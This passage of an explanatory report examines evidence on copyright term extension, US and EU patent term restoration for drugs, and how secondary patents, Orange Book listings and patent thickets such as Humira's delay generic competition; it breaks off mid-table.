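The first argument is that a small increase in pay can produce many new works if many would-be authors are just short of finding it worthwhile to write. Readers would also enjoy the additional books at once, while the cost of a longer term on those books would come only after 80 years. This is a fair criticism of the brief, which measured what authors receive but said little about how they respond. But the response would have to be very strong to make much difference. If a 1% rise in pay brought 1% more books, a 0.33% rise would bring 0.33% more, and even a response ten times as strong would bring only 3.3% more. The argument also doesn't justify extending copyrights on existing works, and Liebowitz and Margolis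 accept that doing so creates no new ones.

They also object to the claim that old works have little value. Most books never sell much, so their disappearance is weak evidence of how long successful books last. In the 1980s Liebowitz sampled 236 titles from the 1920s and found that 41% were still in print after 58 years, as were 54% of the 91 bestsellers among them. This is a good correction to Breyer's 2%, but it does not change the 0.33%, because the economists had already assumed that a book earns as much in its hundredth year as in its first. Lasting sales mainly give the owner more reason to lobby for an extension when the copyright is about to expire.

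Liebowitz and Margolis's third point, that people may overuse a work if no owner looks after it, is the only one that could justify extending existing copyrights. They ask what would have happened to the film *The Grinch* (2000), which cost more than $125 million to make, if the character had appeared in pornography or cigarette advertising just before the release. Inoffensive overuse can also do damage. Artists limit the number of prints they make from a plate partly because buyers value a picture less when they see it everywhere. If free copying lowers the value of a character or an image in this way, one owner who weighs all its uses may get more value from it than many competing users would.

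But this argument applies to works of any age. Breyer asked why it would not also justify protecting Shakespeare and Mozart. Stevens similarly pointed out that films whose copyrights had already expired needed restoration just as much, yet nobody proposed new copyrights for them. Owners had not taken especially good care of their films either. According to a brief Breyer cites, only 63 of 1,200 silent films from the 1920s that were still under copyright were available on DVD at the time of the case. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves say that economists do not yet know whether creators make better use of owned works or unowned ones.

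Finally, they say the economists exaggerated the burden on later creators. Copyright does not cover ideas, and fair use permits parody and criticism. Alice Randall retold *Gone with the Wind* from the point of view of its black characters, and an appeals court let her publish. These limits on copyright help a novelist who can borrow a plot, but they help less when someone needs the work itself, such as a historian who wants to reproduce a photograph or an archive that wants to copy a whole film.

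### What happens when books leave copyright

The cut-off in the 1998 Act made it possible to test some of this by comparing out-of-copyright novels from before 1923 with later ones still under copyright. If copyright owners look after old books, the later novels should be easier to find.

The first evidence suggested that copyright makes books less available. *Property Rights and the Efficient Exploitation of Copyrighted Works* (Heald 2008) compared bestselling novels in the public domain with bestsellers still under copyright, and found that the public-domain novels were substantially more likely to be in print. *The Hole in Our Collective Memory*, an article on Heald's later work, reports that shops offered more new editions of books from the 1910s than of books from the 2000s. Counting editions exaggerates the difference in how many distinct books were on sale, because a popular classic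 that is out of copyright may have dozens of editions at once.

In *The Effects of Intellectual Property on the Market for Existing Creative Works*, the economist Imke Reimers (2013) studied the cut-off in more detail. She collected the ten bestselling novels of each year from 1910 to 1936, 249 titles in all. Her main comparison used those from 1915 to 1930 and looked for a sudden change at 1923, allowing for how often British libraries lent each book and whether its author had won a Pulitzer Prize. A title under copyright had 28 fewer editions in print, about 17 of them paperbacks. E-books cost significantly more under copyright, but hardbacks and paperbacks did not.

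The published version of *Copyright and Generic Entry in Book Publishing* (Reimers, 2019) concluded that readers lost significantly more from the extension than owners gained, which made it "economically inefficient". The American Economic Association's *Lengthy copyrights and orphaned books* (2019) gives her later estimates as 26 fewer editions under copyright and prices about 27% lower without copyright. It adds that cutting the term by one year would benefit readers by a couple of million dollars a year, mostly from orphan works, which are books whose owners nobody can identify. For blockbusters such as *All Quiet on the Western Front*, however, owners gained more from copyright than readers lost.

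Her conclusion about total welfare is in dispute. In *Copyright and Generic Entry in Book Publishing: Comment*, a critic reran her model and found that her data undercounted sales of the leading titles and overstated free downloads. With the critic's corrections, the model showed a welfare gain from copyright that was larger than the loss she had estimated. For new copies alone, the price difference became small and statistically insignificant.

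The method in Reimers's 2013 draft makes the criticism about sales plausible. She inferred Amazon sales from hourly rankings, treating each improvement in an edition's rank as one sale. This can record at most one sale an hour, so it would miss many sales of a very popular book. She also counted a free download from Project Gutenberg, a website of public-domain texts, as equal to a purchase. About a third of the estimated effect on readers came from free digital copies, and people download many free books they would not have bought.

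Liebowitz (2023), in *Have We Misunderstood Copyright's Consequences?*, concludes that extending existing copyrights benefits society, presumably because publishers invest in books that rivals cannot copy. He found that old bestsellers under copyright sold almost four times as many copies on average as those in the public domain, and were slightly more likely to be on sale. They also cost more, by about as much as a typical author's royalty, and the premium was larger for better sellers.

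The sales gap is large, but copyright may not have caused it. The copyrighted books are newer, and readers may simply like a few of them more. *Gone with the Wind*, published in 1936, would probably outsell most novels from 1912 under any law. A stronger test would track sales of the same books before and after their copyrights end, which is possible now that copyrights have been expiring again since 2019.

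The cleanest evidence on prices comes from *Dead poets' property* (Li, MacGarvie and Moser, 2018), which studied Britain's Copyright Act of 1814. The Act happened to lengthen copyright more for books by dead authors than for books by living ones, so the living authors' books show how prices would have moved anyway. Doubling the length of copyright was associated with a price increase of roughly 50%. This shows that owners use their power over price, but it is a poor guide to the price of a 76-year-old novel today. British terms were then far shorter than modern ones, so the added years came earlier in a book's life, when more people wanted it.

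Two other studies bear on the fear of overuse and on how copyright hinders later creators. *Digitization and the Market for Physical Works* (Nagaraj and Reimers, 2023) found that when Google Books put free scans online, sales of the printed versions rose because readers discovered the books. Independent publishers also brought out new editions. Free use therefore increased demand, at least for plain copies of old books. *Effects of Copyrights on Science* found that after a Second World War programme weakened copyright on science books and made them cheaper, later scientists built on those books more, as measured by citations. Neither study covers films or characters, where the worry about misuse is strongest, so the *Grinch* argument remains largely untested.

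The evidence supports a possible case for longer terms almost only for a few famous works. A renewal requirement can separate these works from the rest, whereas a blanket extension lengthens every term. Under the old renewal rule, a second term cost only a few dollars, and fewer than 15% of owners applied for one. Liebowitz thinks his results favour a copyright that owners could renew indefinitely. That would free orphan works, the source of most of the gain Reimers found from shorter terms, but it would leave the most valuable works with no end date.

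## Patent time given back for regulatory delay

The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 restores part of the patent time that a drug loses to testing and regulatory review. In exchange, drug companies had to accept rules that bring cheap copies to market much sooner, whereas the copyright owners who gained 20 years in 1998 gave up almost nothing.

### The trade of 1984

Both halves of the drug industry had complaints that dated back to 1962. Before then, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected within 60 days of receiving evidence that it was safe. In 1962 Congress began to require proof that a drug works, and made companies wait for the FDA's approval. A patent at that time lasted 17 years from the date of grant, so longer trials used up more of it. *Patents, Innovation, and Competition in Pharmaceuticals* (Hemphill and Sampat, 2025) gives the example of a patent granted in 1970 on a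 drug that stayed in trials until 1975, when only 12 years of the patent were left.

The FDA let generic makers copy drugs from before 1962 without new clinical trials, but they had to test any later drug as if it were new. Few companies would pay for that when any rival could then enter the same market. Reportedly, more than 100 of these later drugs had no generic competitor even after their patents expired.

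The Act gave generic makers the short approval route they use today, the right to prepare a copy before the patent ends, and a public list of relevant patents. Originators got back some patent time and a guaranteed period of regulatory exclusivity. Generic firms and others who thought patents were already too long insisted on capping the returned time. Hemphill and Sampat judge the generic side of the bargain a success, and cite an estimate that generics saved American buyers $445 billion in 2023.

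The Act also treated existing rights more strictly than the copyright acts had. Drugs already on sale generally got no extra time. An existing patent on a drug still in trials or under review could gain at most two years, while patents on later drugs could gain up to five. This matches the reasoning in the economists' brief in *Eldred*.

### Roche v. Bolar and the right to prepare

In early 1983 the generic maker Bolar decided to copy Dalmane, a successful sleeping pill sold by Roche. Roche's patent on the active ingredient ran until 17 January 1984, and approval of a copy could take more than two years. So Bolar started at once, buying five kilograms of the ingredient from a foreign manufacturer to make capsules and run the tests the FDA required. It did not intend to sell its copy before the patent expired. Roche sued in July, arguing that the tests were illegal because a patent forbids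 others to use the invention as well as to sell it.

The trial court sided with Bolar because the quantity was tiny and the use experimental. The Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, reversed that decision in *Roche Products Inc. v. Bolar Pharmaceutical Co* (1984), three months after the patent had expired. Since an 1813 opinion, courts had excused experiments on patented inventions only when they were done out of curiosity or for amusement, and Bolar was experimenting "solely for business reasons". The judges also refused to make a new exception for generic drugs, because Congress was already considering bills on the subject.

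Roche even asked the court to order Bolar's test data destroyed, which would have sent Bolar back to the start of the approval process. The judges left the remedy to the trial court but made clear they were reluctant to go that far, saying that Bolar had acted in good faith and that money might be enough.

The case shows how a ban on preparation lengthens a monopoly after its formal end. Suppose it takes two years to test a copy and get it approved. If rivals may prepare while the patent is in force, they can start two years early and begin selling the day after it expires. If they have to wait for it to expire before starting, the holder sells alone for two years beyond the term the law granted. This extra time grows whenever the regulator asks for more tests, because preparation then takes longer. The court mentioned the claim that drug companies gained "upwards of 2 years" by blocking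 such tests.

Congress reversed the ruling five months later, in September 1984. Under the Hatch-Waxman Act's safe harbour, making or using a patented invention solely to produce information for the drug regulator does not infringe the patent.

In *Eli Lilly & Co. v. Medtronic, Inc.* (1990), the US Supreme Court ruled by six votes to two that the safe harbour covered medical devices as well as drugs. Eli Lilly had sued Medtronic for testing an implantable heart defibrillator, arguing that the safe harbour covered only drugs. Justice Scalia explained that the approval requirement distorts a patent's term in two ways. The holder earns nothing in the early years while waiting for approval, and rivals who cannot prepare until the patent expires are kept off the market for longer. Congress had corrected the first distortion for devices by letting patent owners get time back. Scalia found it implausible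 that Congress would leave the second in place, because owners would then get time back and also keep the extra time without competition after expiry.

### How the American formula works

The U.S. Code's *Extension of patent term* divides the time before a drug's launch into two phases. The testing phase runs from the day human trials may begin until the company applies for approval. The approval phase runs from the application until the FDA approves the drug. The company gets back half of the testing phase and all of the approval phase, counting only time after the patent was granted. The FDA subtracts any period in which the company did not act with due diligence.

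Let T and A be the countable years of testing and approval, and R the years left on the patent when the FDA approves the drug. The extension E is the smallest of three numbers:

E = min(T/2 + A, 5, 14 − R)

The second number is a five-year cap on the extension. The third is a 14-year limit on how long an extended patent can run after approval, so a patent with 14 or more years left at approval gets no extension.

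Suppose a drug's patent is granted less than 4 years after filing and expires 20 years after filing. Counting from the filing date, trials start in year 4, the company applies for approval in year 10, and the FDA approves the drug in year 11.5. T is 6 years and A is 1.5 years, so the extension is 6/2 + 1.5 = 4.5 years, which is under the five-year cap. It raises the patent time left at approval from 8.5 years to 13, which is under the 14-year cap.

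A second drug also enters trials in year 4 but spends only three years in them. The company applies in year 7 and wins approval in year 8.5. Half the testing phase plus the approval phase comes to 3 years. But the patent still has 11.5 years left at approval, and the extended term can't run more than 14 years past that date, so the company gets only 2.5 years.

Celgene's claim for Revlimid follows the same arithmetic. The drug spent about 1,804 days in testing and 265 under review. Half the testing time plus the full review time is about 1,167 days, within a day of the 1,166 Celgene requested.

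The company must apply within 60 days of the drug's approval. It can extend only one patent per product, and only once. The approval must be the first for the active ingredient, so a new salt of an old ingredient does not qualify. The company may choose a patent on the product, a way of using it or a way of making it. During the added time, a product patent covers only the approved uses. If a patent is about to expire while the FDA is still reviewing the drug, the patent office can extend it by up to a year at a time, at most five times.

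Two of the rules stop companies from creating the delay they want compensated. Review time before the patent is granted does not count, so a company can't lengthen its extension by getting its patent late. For 180 days after the FDA publishes its calculation, outsiders can also petition for a finding that the company was slow.

Congress considered a looser rule that would have allowed extensions of later patents on the same drug. According to Feldman's *Patent Term Extensions and the Last Man Standing* (2023), the patent office supported this amendment, but the House Judiciary Committee rejected it, reasoning that only the first patent "experiences any substantial regulatory delay". The stricter rule prevents a company from extending several patents on one drug, but not from owning several. Feldman found that another protection outlasted the core patent for about three quarters of the drugs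 she studied.

### Patent office delay and the European certificate

The patent office can cause delay too. This did inventors little harm when the term ran from the date of grant, but since 1995 the term has run for 20 years from filing, so a slow examination uses up part of it. Congress therefore created a remedy called patent term adjustment, and expanded it in 1999. USPTO's examination manual distinguishes adjustment, for delays within the office, from extension, for "Delays at other Agencies". Adjustment is available even for inventions that need no regulator's approval.

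A drug patent can have both an adjustment and an extension, because the extension starts from the adjusted expiry date. But the adjusted time counts towards the 14-year cap, so if the second drug's patent had gained a year through adjustment, its extension would have shrunk from 2.5 years to 1.5.

In the EU, the extra time is a separate right called a supplementary protection certificate, which begins when the patent ends. Medicines Law & Policy's *European Union Review of Pharma Incentives Supplementary Protection Certificates* (2019) traces it to competition between countries. The United States began restoring patent time in 1984 and Japan in 1987. France and Italy then passed similar laws, and in 1992 the EU adopted a single regulation to keep national rules from multiplying. The regulation also covered some medicines already on sale, generally those first approved since the start of 1985.

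A certificate lasts for the time between the patent filing and the first European approval, minus five years, up to a maximum of five years, so the holder can have up to 15 years of protection after approval. The EU does not consider how much of the delay was spent on testing or whether the company was diligent. The table shows the results under both systems for the two drugs above and a third with eight years of trials.

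| Years of trials | Approval (years from filing) | Patent left at approval | US extension | Total in the US | EU certificate | Total in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 2.5 | 14 | 3.5 | 15 |
| 6 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 13 | 5 | 13.5 |
| 8 | 13.5 | 6.5 | 5 | 11.5 | 5 | 11.5 |

Both systems partly close the gap in protection between quick and slow drugs. Without compensation, the slowest drug would have five years less protection than the quickest. Compensation reduces this difference to 2.5 years in the United States and 3.5 years in Europe.

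Companies have tested the limits of the European rule. The formula gives no extra time for a drug approved within five years of the patent filing, but the EU adds six months to a certificate if the company tests the drug in children. In 2007 Merck applied for certificates on its diabetes drug sitagliptin to collect those six months. National patent offices disagreed about whether a certificate could have a length of zero or less. The EU's Court of Justice decided in 2011 that it could, so a certificate of minus three months gives three months of protection once the bonus is added. The court also allowed a certificate for a new use of an old ingredient in 2012, but reversed that position in 2020.

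Europe also took longer to give generic makers a full right to prepare. A generic maker with an approved copy cannot sell it on the day protection expires if it has no stock. In 2019 the EU began to let companies manufacture for export outside the EU, and for stockpiling during the last six months of a certificate.

More than 60 countries now offer extensions of this kind, according to *Patent and Marketing Exclusivities 101 for Drug Developers*. Trade agreements helped spread them, as they did with copyright extensions. China agreed to patent extensions in its January 2020 trade deal with the United States and added them to its patent law that October, according to *Patent Term Extension for Innovative Drugs in China*.

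In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a 12-month extension of the certificate as part of a biotechnology law. Copenhagen Economics' *The value and cost of SPC extension* (2026), a study on the website of the drug makers' federation EFPIA, argues that the extension would make the EU more attractive for pharmaceutical investment. But a certificate rewards sales in Europe no matter where the company did its research, so it gives a firm little reason to do that research in Europe. *Supplementary protection certificates and their impact on access to medicines in Europe* (2020), which examines three drugs for hepatitis C and cancer, calls the usual justifications for certificates "deeply questionable" and concludes that they have heavily delayed competition.

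### How much time companies get back

Hemphill and Sampat examined 826 drugs with new active ingredients, approved in the United States between 1985 and 2020, and found that 69% had an extended patent. The average extension was 1,076 days, or just under three years. The five-year limit, or the two-year limit for drugs already in trials in 1984, cut short 30% of the extensions, and the 14-year limit cut short another 26%.

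*Study: Patent Term Restoration Extends Drug Patents by About 3 Years* (Mezher, 2019) reports a lower rate of use, found in a study by Beall, Darrow and Kesselheim. Of the 170 top-selling drugs in their sample, which had a first generic approved between 2000 and 2012, 49% had received an extension. Much of the difference arises because most of the drugs without an extension were new formulations of old products, which do not qualify and which Hemphill and Sampat left out. The typical extension was about the same, with a median of 2.75 years.

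Drugs with an extension had a median of 13.75 years before generic entry, against 10 years for the others. Restoration can't be credited with the whole difference, because the extended drugs were new chemicals and the others were mostly reformulated ones. For 26% of the extended drugs, generic entry coincided with the end of the extension, so the restored time probably did delay competition. Most of the rest got generic rivals well after the extended patent had expired, so something else was keeping generics out.

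Companies usually choose to extend the patent on the active ingredient. These primary patents make up 28% of all patents on the extended drugs in Hemphill and Sampat's data, but 73% of the patents that companies chose to extend. Secondary patents often expire later, but they are more likely to fail in court, and a company gets only one extension.

Drug companies get back much less patent time than they lose. According to the University of Akron, Lietzan and Acri collected every patent term restoration from 1984 to April 2017, covering 642 drugs. Clinical development took 6.04 years on average, and companies got 2.87 years back, according to the research centre C-IP2. Without restoration, these patents would have had 8.71 years left at approval on average.

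### Whether the extra time raises investment

In principle, returned patent time should encourage research far more than the 1998 copyright extension could, because it comes much sooner. At a 7% discount rate and with steady sales, the 4.5 extra years in the first example raise the patent's value by about a third, and the 2.5 years in the second raise it by about 13%.

It is harder to establish whether companies respond by developing more drugs, and few studies have measured it. The best evidence concerns which drugs they develop. Hemphill and Sampat found that drugs with longer trials have shorter effective patent terms, even after restoration. They also cite Budish, Roin and Williams, who found that companies invest too little in cancer drugs that need long trials. This underinvestment is consistent with the length of protection affecting research, but it doesn't isolate that effect, because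 long trials also delay a drug's income. A company that wants income sooner would avoid them however long its patent lasted.

*Patent Length, Innovation, and the Role of Technology Disclosure Externalities* (Bertolotti, 2022) examines a change in American patent length that companies knew about in advance and that affected some technical fields more than others. Research and innovation fell once companies expected the longer term, and kept falling after it took effect. This weakens the assumption that a longer term must produce more research. The study cannot show that restoring patent time for drugs failed, because it covers technology in general and drug companies depend on patents more than most.

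Hemphill and Sampat conclude that the right length of protection was unknown in 1984 and is still unclear. They are more confident that restoring only part of the lost time penalises slow research. If the aim is equal protection for all drugs, they say, the law should restore all the time lost in trials or start the patent term at approval. One compromise they propose would let a company list only one patent, whose lost time would be fully restored.

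### Extensions for single products

Companies that lost time and could not recover it under a general rule have asked Congress to lengthen the patent terms of individual products, much as Oliver Evans did for his flour mill. Congress passed two such provisions in 1983, before the general rule existed. The first was for the sweetener aspartame, whose approval the FDA had suspended for years while it looked into safety objections. The provision was part of the Orphan Drug Act, a law about treatments for rare diseases, and it identified aspartame by its regulatory history instead of by name. Congress repealed both provisions in 2011.

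Schering-Plough had less success in extending its patent on the allergy drug Claritin. The patent could gain only two years because the drug was already under development when Congress passed the Hatch-Waxman Act. The company argued that an unusually slow FDA review had used up much more of the patent's term than that. Bills introduced in 1999 would have let the patent office reconsider a few drugs in the same position, but Congress did not pass them.

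The best-known case concerns Angiomax, a blood thinner sold by The Medicines Company. The FDA approved it on the evening of Friday 15 December 2000, and the company applied for its patent extension on 14 February 2001. The patent office counted the 60 days allowed for applying from the day of approval and rejected the application as late. If the count had started on the following Monday, the application would have been on time. The patent was due to expire in March 2010, and an extension could add almost five years, keeping it in force until 15 December 2014, exactly 14 years after approval.

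The company spent years lobbying Congress and also went to court. In August 2010 a federal judge accepted its way of counting the days, and a generic maker tried to appeal. In September 2011 Congress settled the question in the America Invents Act, a broad reform of patent law. Under the new clause, if the FDA sends an approval after 4:30 p.m. Eastern time, or on a weekend or holiday, the 60 days start on the next business day. The clause applies to every company and does not mention Angiomax, but it covered the Angiomax dispute because Congress also applied it to any application whose rejection was then "subject to judicial review", according to the notes in the U.S. Code.

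The counting rule is reasonable, and the company would have been entitled to the extra time if it had filed two days earlier. Generic makers also had a fair complaint, because they had planned around the published statutory deadline. The aspartame and Angiomax provisions both passed as short clauses in large bills that Congress wanted for other reasons, and each described its product in general terms without naming it.

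## Secondary patents on the same drug

A company may extend the term of only one patent on a drug, but it may own as many patents as the patent office will grant. Most of the others are secondary patents, which cover features of the drug other than its active ingredient. A later patent may expire after the earlier ones, and a large group of patents gives a rival more lawsuits to win. Frakes and Wasserman call the first effect evergreening and the second thicketing in *Unveiling the Patent Landscape of Biologic Drugs* (2026).

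### What later patents cover

After the primary patent, companies apply for others as they develop a tablet or an injection, settle on a dose, find new uses and set up production.

| Feature | Example | How a rival might avoid the patent |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | A slow-release tablet of the bladder drug Myrbetriq | Use other inactive ingredients, if the copy still performs the same |
| Dose | An injection of the arthritis drug Humira every two weeks | Difficult, because a copy normally carries the same dosing instructions |
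| Crystal form | A crystalline form of the ingredient in Revlimid | Make another form, if a stable one exists |
| New use | Mirapex for restless legs | Leave that use off the label |
| Device | The dose counter in Teva's ProAir inhaler | Design another device that patients can use in the same way |
| Manufacture | A way of growing the cells that produce Humira | Use another process |

It became safer for generic makers to leave a use off a drug's label in June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ended a patent suit over a generic heart drug whose label did this. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Generics Cos. Get More Freedom In High Court Patent Ruling* think generic makers can learn from the decision how to avoid similar suits.

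Each secondary patent lasts 20 years from its own filing date because the law treats it as covering a separate invention. If a company files for the ingredient in year 0, the tablet in year 8 and a new dose in year 12, the patents expire in years 20, 28 and 32. The company can't keep doing this forever, because new patents on an old drug get harder to obtain. Frakes and Wasserman point out that an examiner compares each application with everything already public, including the company's own earlier patents.

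### Continuations and terminal disclaimers

A company can also get several patents from one invention. A continuation application reuses the description in an earlier application but makes different claims, the numbered sentences that define what others may not do. The company must file it while an application in the same family is still pending. The new patent keeps the original filing date and its 20-year term runs from then, so a continuation granted in year 15 normally lasts only five more years.

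Companies have ordinary reasons to seek further patents on the same drug. Sean Tu, a law professor and critic of the practice, told BioSpace that a company in a hurry may first seek a narrow, easily defended patent and later a broader one. A company can also wait to see a rival's product and then write claims that cover it, as long as the original description supports them.

Under American law, an owner can patent an obvious variant of something it has already patented only if it files a terminal disclaimer, which gives up any time the second patent would run beyond the first. The disclaimer matters when the two patents have different filing dates, or when the second has gained extra time for delays at the patent office. Both patents must also stay with one owner, so that a rival won't face separate suits from different owners.

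A terminal disclaimer keeps the second patent from extending the nominal term, but a rival still faces two patents. Courts presume each one valid, and a ruling against the first does not automatically cancel the second. The patent that the disclaimer saves can therefore lengthen the effective term, because a rival has to defeat it as well.

Claims in the same patent family can be very similar. *Serial patent litigation* (Bonis, Kesselheim and Tu, 2025) compares two of Astellas's patents on Myrbetriq. The first covers a slow-release form containing a polymer with a molecular weight of 100,000 to 8,000,000, and its continuation covers a tablet with a range of 200,000 to 7,000,000. The first allows six polymers and 20 additives, while the second names one of each. Bonis and colleagues see no substantial difference. The narrower claim can still help Astellas, because an old publication describing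 a polymer with a molecular weight of 150,000 might invalidate the first patent but not the second.

### The Orange Book and the 30-month stay

In the Orange Book, the FDA's patent register, a brand-name company must list its patents on the active ingredient, the finished product and the approved uses. The register excludes patents on manufacturing processes.

A generic maker that does not want to wait for a listed patent to expire challenges the patent in its application, through a statement called a paragraph IV certification. Congress made filing such an application an act of infringement, so a court can settle the dispute before the generic maker sells anything.

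If the owner sues within 45 days, the 30-month stay on approval begins, and it ends early if the generic maker wins. To keep a product off the market during a lawsuit, a patent owner must normally persuade a judge that it will probably win. Here the owner gets the delay just by listing a patent and suing on it. But the stay often delays the generic by less than 30 months, because it overlaps with the FDA's review and with other patents still in force.

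Companies therefore have a reason to list patents that don't belong in the Orange Book, and by the late 1990s there was growing evidence that some did. The FDA says it lacks the expertise to check the listings, and in 2001 the Federal Circuit ruled that generic makers could not sue to have a patent removed. In 2003 Congress allowed generic makers to ask a court to order a removal, but only as a counterclaim after the patent's owner has sued them. The same reform generally limited the stay to patents listed before the generic maker applied, so a company can no longer start another 30-month stay by listing a new patent during the lawsuit.

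### Teva v. Amneal

The counterclaim led to an important ruling on device patents, the Federal Circuit's *Teva Branded Pharmaceutical Products R&D, Inc. v. Amneal Pharmaceuticals of New York* (2024). Teva had listed nine unexpired patents in the Orange Book for ProAir HFA, an asthma inhaler approved in 2004. Five covered parts of the inhaler, such as its dose counter, and the last of these was due to expire in 2032. When Amneal applied to sell a generic version, Teva sued, which started the 30-month stay. Amneal then used the counterclaim to ask the court to order Teva to remove the five patents from the Orange Book.

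The statute allows a listing only if a copy could infringe the patent and the patent "claims the drug". Teva argued that a patent on any part of the approved inhaler met the second condition. The judges held that a patent must claim at least the active ingredient, here albuterol. Another appeals court had reached the same result for an insulin pen in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Patent Listing in FDA’s Orange Book*.

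Many other listings fail this test. *Tertiary Patents on Drugs Approved by the FDA* (Teng, Tu and colleagues, 2026) covers 331 products with at least one listed device patent. Of the 3,241 patent listings for these products, 1,751 were for device patents, and about 60% of those did not mention the active ingredient in their claims. For 43 products, the companies had listed only device patents. One company had used each of 22 injector-pen patents on at least five products.

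The Federal Circuit refused to rehear the case in March 2025. That May the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, sent companies a new round of warning letters disputing more than 200 patents on 17 brand-name products, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FTC Revives Orange Book Listing Challenges*. Teva settled with Amneal in July, ending expectations of an appeal to the Supreme Court, as Bolger (2025) reported in *Teva draws line under asthma inhaler feud with US rival*. In December Teva asked the FDA to remove more than 200 listings. The FTC says the removals will help generic versions of more than 30 products, including asthma inhalers and adrenaline injectors. It also says other companies have withdrawn most of their disputed listings.

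Improper listings may also cost a company money. MLex's *Teva settlement with QVAR end payors in US antitrust case* (2026) reports that a judge preliminarily approved a $35 million settlement in April 2026. Insurers and other buyers had accused Teva of illegally delaying generic versions of QVAR, another of its inhalers.

Removing a listing does not cancel the patent. Teva can still sue over a dose counter, but it must persuade a judge to block the copy instead of getting an automatic 30-month delay. Companies may be able to keep future device patents on the list by naming the active ingredient in the claims, as about 40% of the device patents in the study by Teng and colleagues already did. The FDA has not said which device patents qualify. Its June 2026 draft guidance on listing forms does not cover eligibility, according to WilmerHale's *FDA Issues New Guidance for Submitting Patent Information*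 (2026).

### The arithmetic of a thicket

Suppose a rival must defeat n patents before it can sell, and each patent survives a challenge with probability p. If the outcomes are independent, the rival defeats all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one survives is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If ten patents each have a 30% chance of surviving a challenge, a rival has about a 3% chance (0.7^10) of defeating all ten.

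| Chance that each patent survives | 1 patent | 4 patents | 10 patents | 20 patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 65% | 88% |
| 30% | 30% | 76% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

An ordinary drug in the Orange Book has three or four patents, according to Frakes and Wasserman. They found over 11,500 patents on 515 biologics, or about 22 each. They also cite a study by Horrow and colleagues of six top-selling biologics, whose median number of patents was eight at FDA approval and peaked at 41 about 13 years later.

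The formula overstates the chance that at least one patent survives when the patents are nearly identical, because their outcomes aren't independent. An old publication that invalidates one will often invalidate the others. If ten patents either all survive or all fail, the chance that at least one survives is 30%, the same as for a single patent. If they form two independent families of five, and the patents within each family all survive or all fail, the chance is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. For a real thicket, the chance is somewhere between 30% and 97%.

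p also has to account for rivals that avoid a patent without defeating it. A strong patent on one manufacturing process doesn't block a company that uses another. Secondary patents often fail in court, but a patent thicket can keep rivals out even when most of its patents are weak.

### Humira

AbbVie's Humira, an injected antibody for rheumatoid arthritis and other immune diseases, is the best-known example. Biologics are outside the Orange Book system, so AbbVie could not get an automatic 30-month stay. Rivals also had less information, because a biosimilar maker sees the originator's list of patents only if it joins the "patent dance", an exchange that begins after it has developed its product and applied for approval.

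The FDA approved Humira on 31 December 2002, and its primary US patent expired on 31 December 2016. AbbVie filed 247 patent applications on the drug and obtained 132 patents on doses, formulations, uses and manufacture. The last of these patents expires in 2034.

Amgen won approval for a biosimilar in September 2016. AbbVie had already sued it over ten patents and had identified about 60 that it thought Amgen would infringe. Some of the patents were weak. In 2017, after challenges by other biosimilar makers, the patent office ruled against three that covered injections every two weeks. But if each of 60 patents had a 5% chance of being upheld, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would be upheld was still 95%. Many of the patents overlapped, so the true figure was lower, but Amgen would have had to pay for the lawsuits to learn whether any would be upheld.

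In September 2017 Amgen agreed to pay AbbVie royalties and to stay out of the US market until 31 January 2023. AbbVie let Amgen enter Europe on 16 October 2018. Eight other companies had settled by May 2019, with US entry dates between the middle and end of 2023.

| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for the antibody itself ends | 31 December 2016 | 16 October 2018 |
| First biosimilar on sale | 31 January 2023 | 16 October 2018 |
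| Time in between | 6 years and 1 month | None |

Protection for the antibody in Humira lasted longer in Europe than in the United States because it included a supplementary protection certificate, yet Europeans got biosimilars more than four years before Americans did. AbbVie sold about $18.6 billion of Humira in the United States in 2022, or roughly $1.5 billion for each month without competition.

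The number of patents is a plausible reason for the difference. Frakes and Wasserman cite a study by Goode and Chao that compared litigated Humira patents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The United States had more patents and more near-duplicates linked by terminal disclaimers, and competitors entered later there. A comparison of one drug in three countries can't prove that the patents caused the delay, and the courts also differed. An English judge ruled in 2017 that the two-week dosing was obvious.

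In 2019, union health funds, the city of Baltimore and other American buyers sued AbbVie under competition law. They argued that the thicket was an illegal way to keep a monopoly, and that AbbVie had let its rivals enter the European market early in return for entering the American market late. A federal judge in Chicago dismissed the case in 2020. Applying for patents generally doesn't break competition law unless the applications are a sham, and more than half of AbbVie's had succeeded.

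The appeals court agreed in August 2022. Judge Easterbrook saw nothing wrong with AbbVie holding 132 patents if it had made 132 inventions, and noted that Thomas Edison had held 1,093. The buyers had not offered to prove that every patent was invalid. The court also accepted the settlements, because they let rivals enter before the last patents expired and AbbVie had not paid the rivals to wait.

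The buyers thus faced the same problem as Amgen. To show that the thicket had unlawfully kept biosimilars off the market, they would have had to defeat every patent in it.

### Suing again on the next patent

AbbVie could threaten rivals with dozens of patents at once, but a company can also sue over its patents one after another. Bonis and colleagues call this serial litigation and describe Astellas's suits over Myrbetriq in detail.

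Astellas sued nine generic makers in 2016. They settled in April 2020, apparently on terms that allowed generics from April 2024. In November 2020 Astellas sued all nine again over a new patent. A trial court invalidated it, but Astellas appealed and six of the nine settled again. In 2023 Astellas obtained another patent and sued the remaining three, and Sandoz then settled. Lupin and Zydus began selling their generics in 2024 while the lawsuits were pending, and Astellas sued twice more, over continuations of the patents from the second and third rounds.

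A generic maker that sells before a patent lawsuit ends takes a large risk. Suppose the brand-name company earns $100 on a sale and the generic maker would earn $20. If the generic maker takes the sale and later loses in court, it may owe the full $100. Its expected profit falls to zero once the chance of losing reaches 20%. Two patents are enough to create that risk if each has an independent 11% chance of holding up.

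Defending a case also costs a generic maker an average of $6.2 million. Julia Pike, head of intellectual property at Sandoz, told BioSpace that the first round alone doubles the cost of developing a generic. Her company has an interest in the matter, but a Delaware judge who hears many of these cases made a similar point in 2024, when he doubted that a poor chance of winning would deter a brand-name company from suing repeatedly.

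Bonis and colleagues list four drugs with repeated suits. The possible delay they measure starts on the date generics won the first case, or could have entered the market under the first settlement, and ends when the last patent in the last case expires.

| Drug | Rounds of lawsuits | Possible delay |
|---|---|---|
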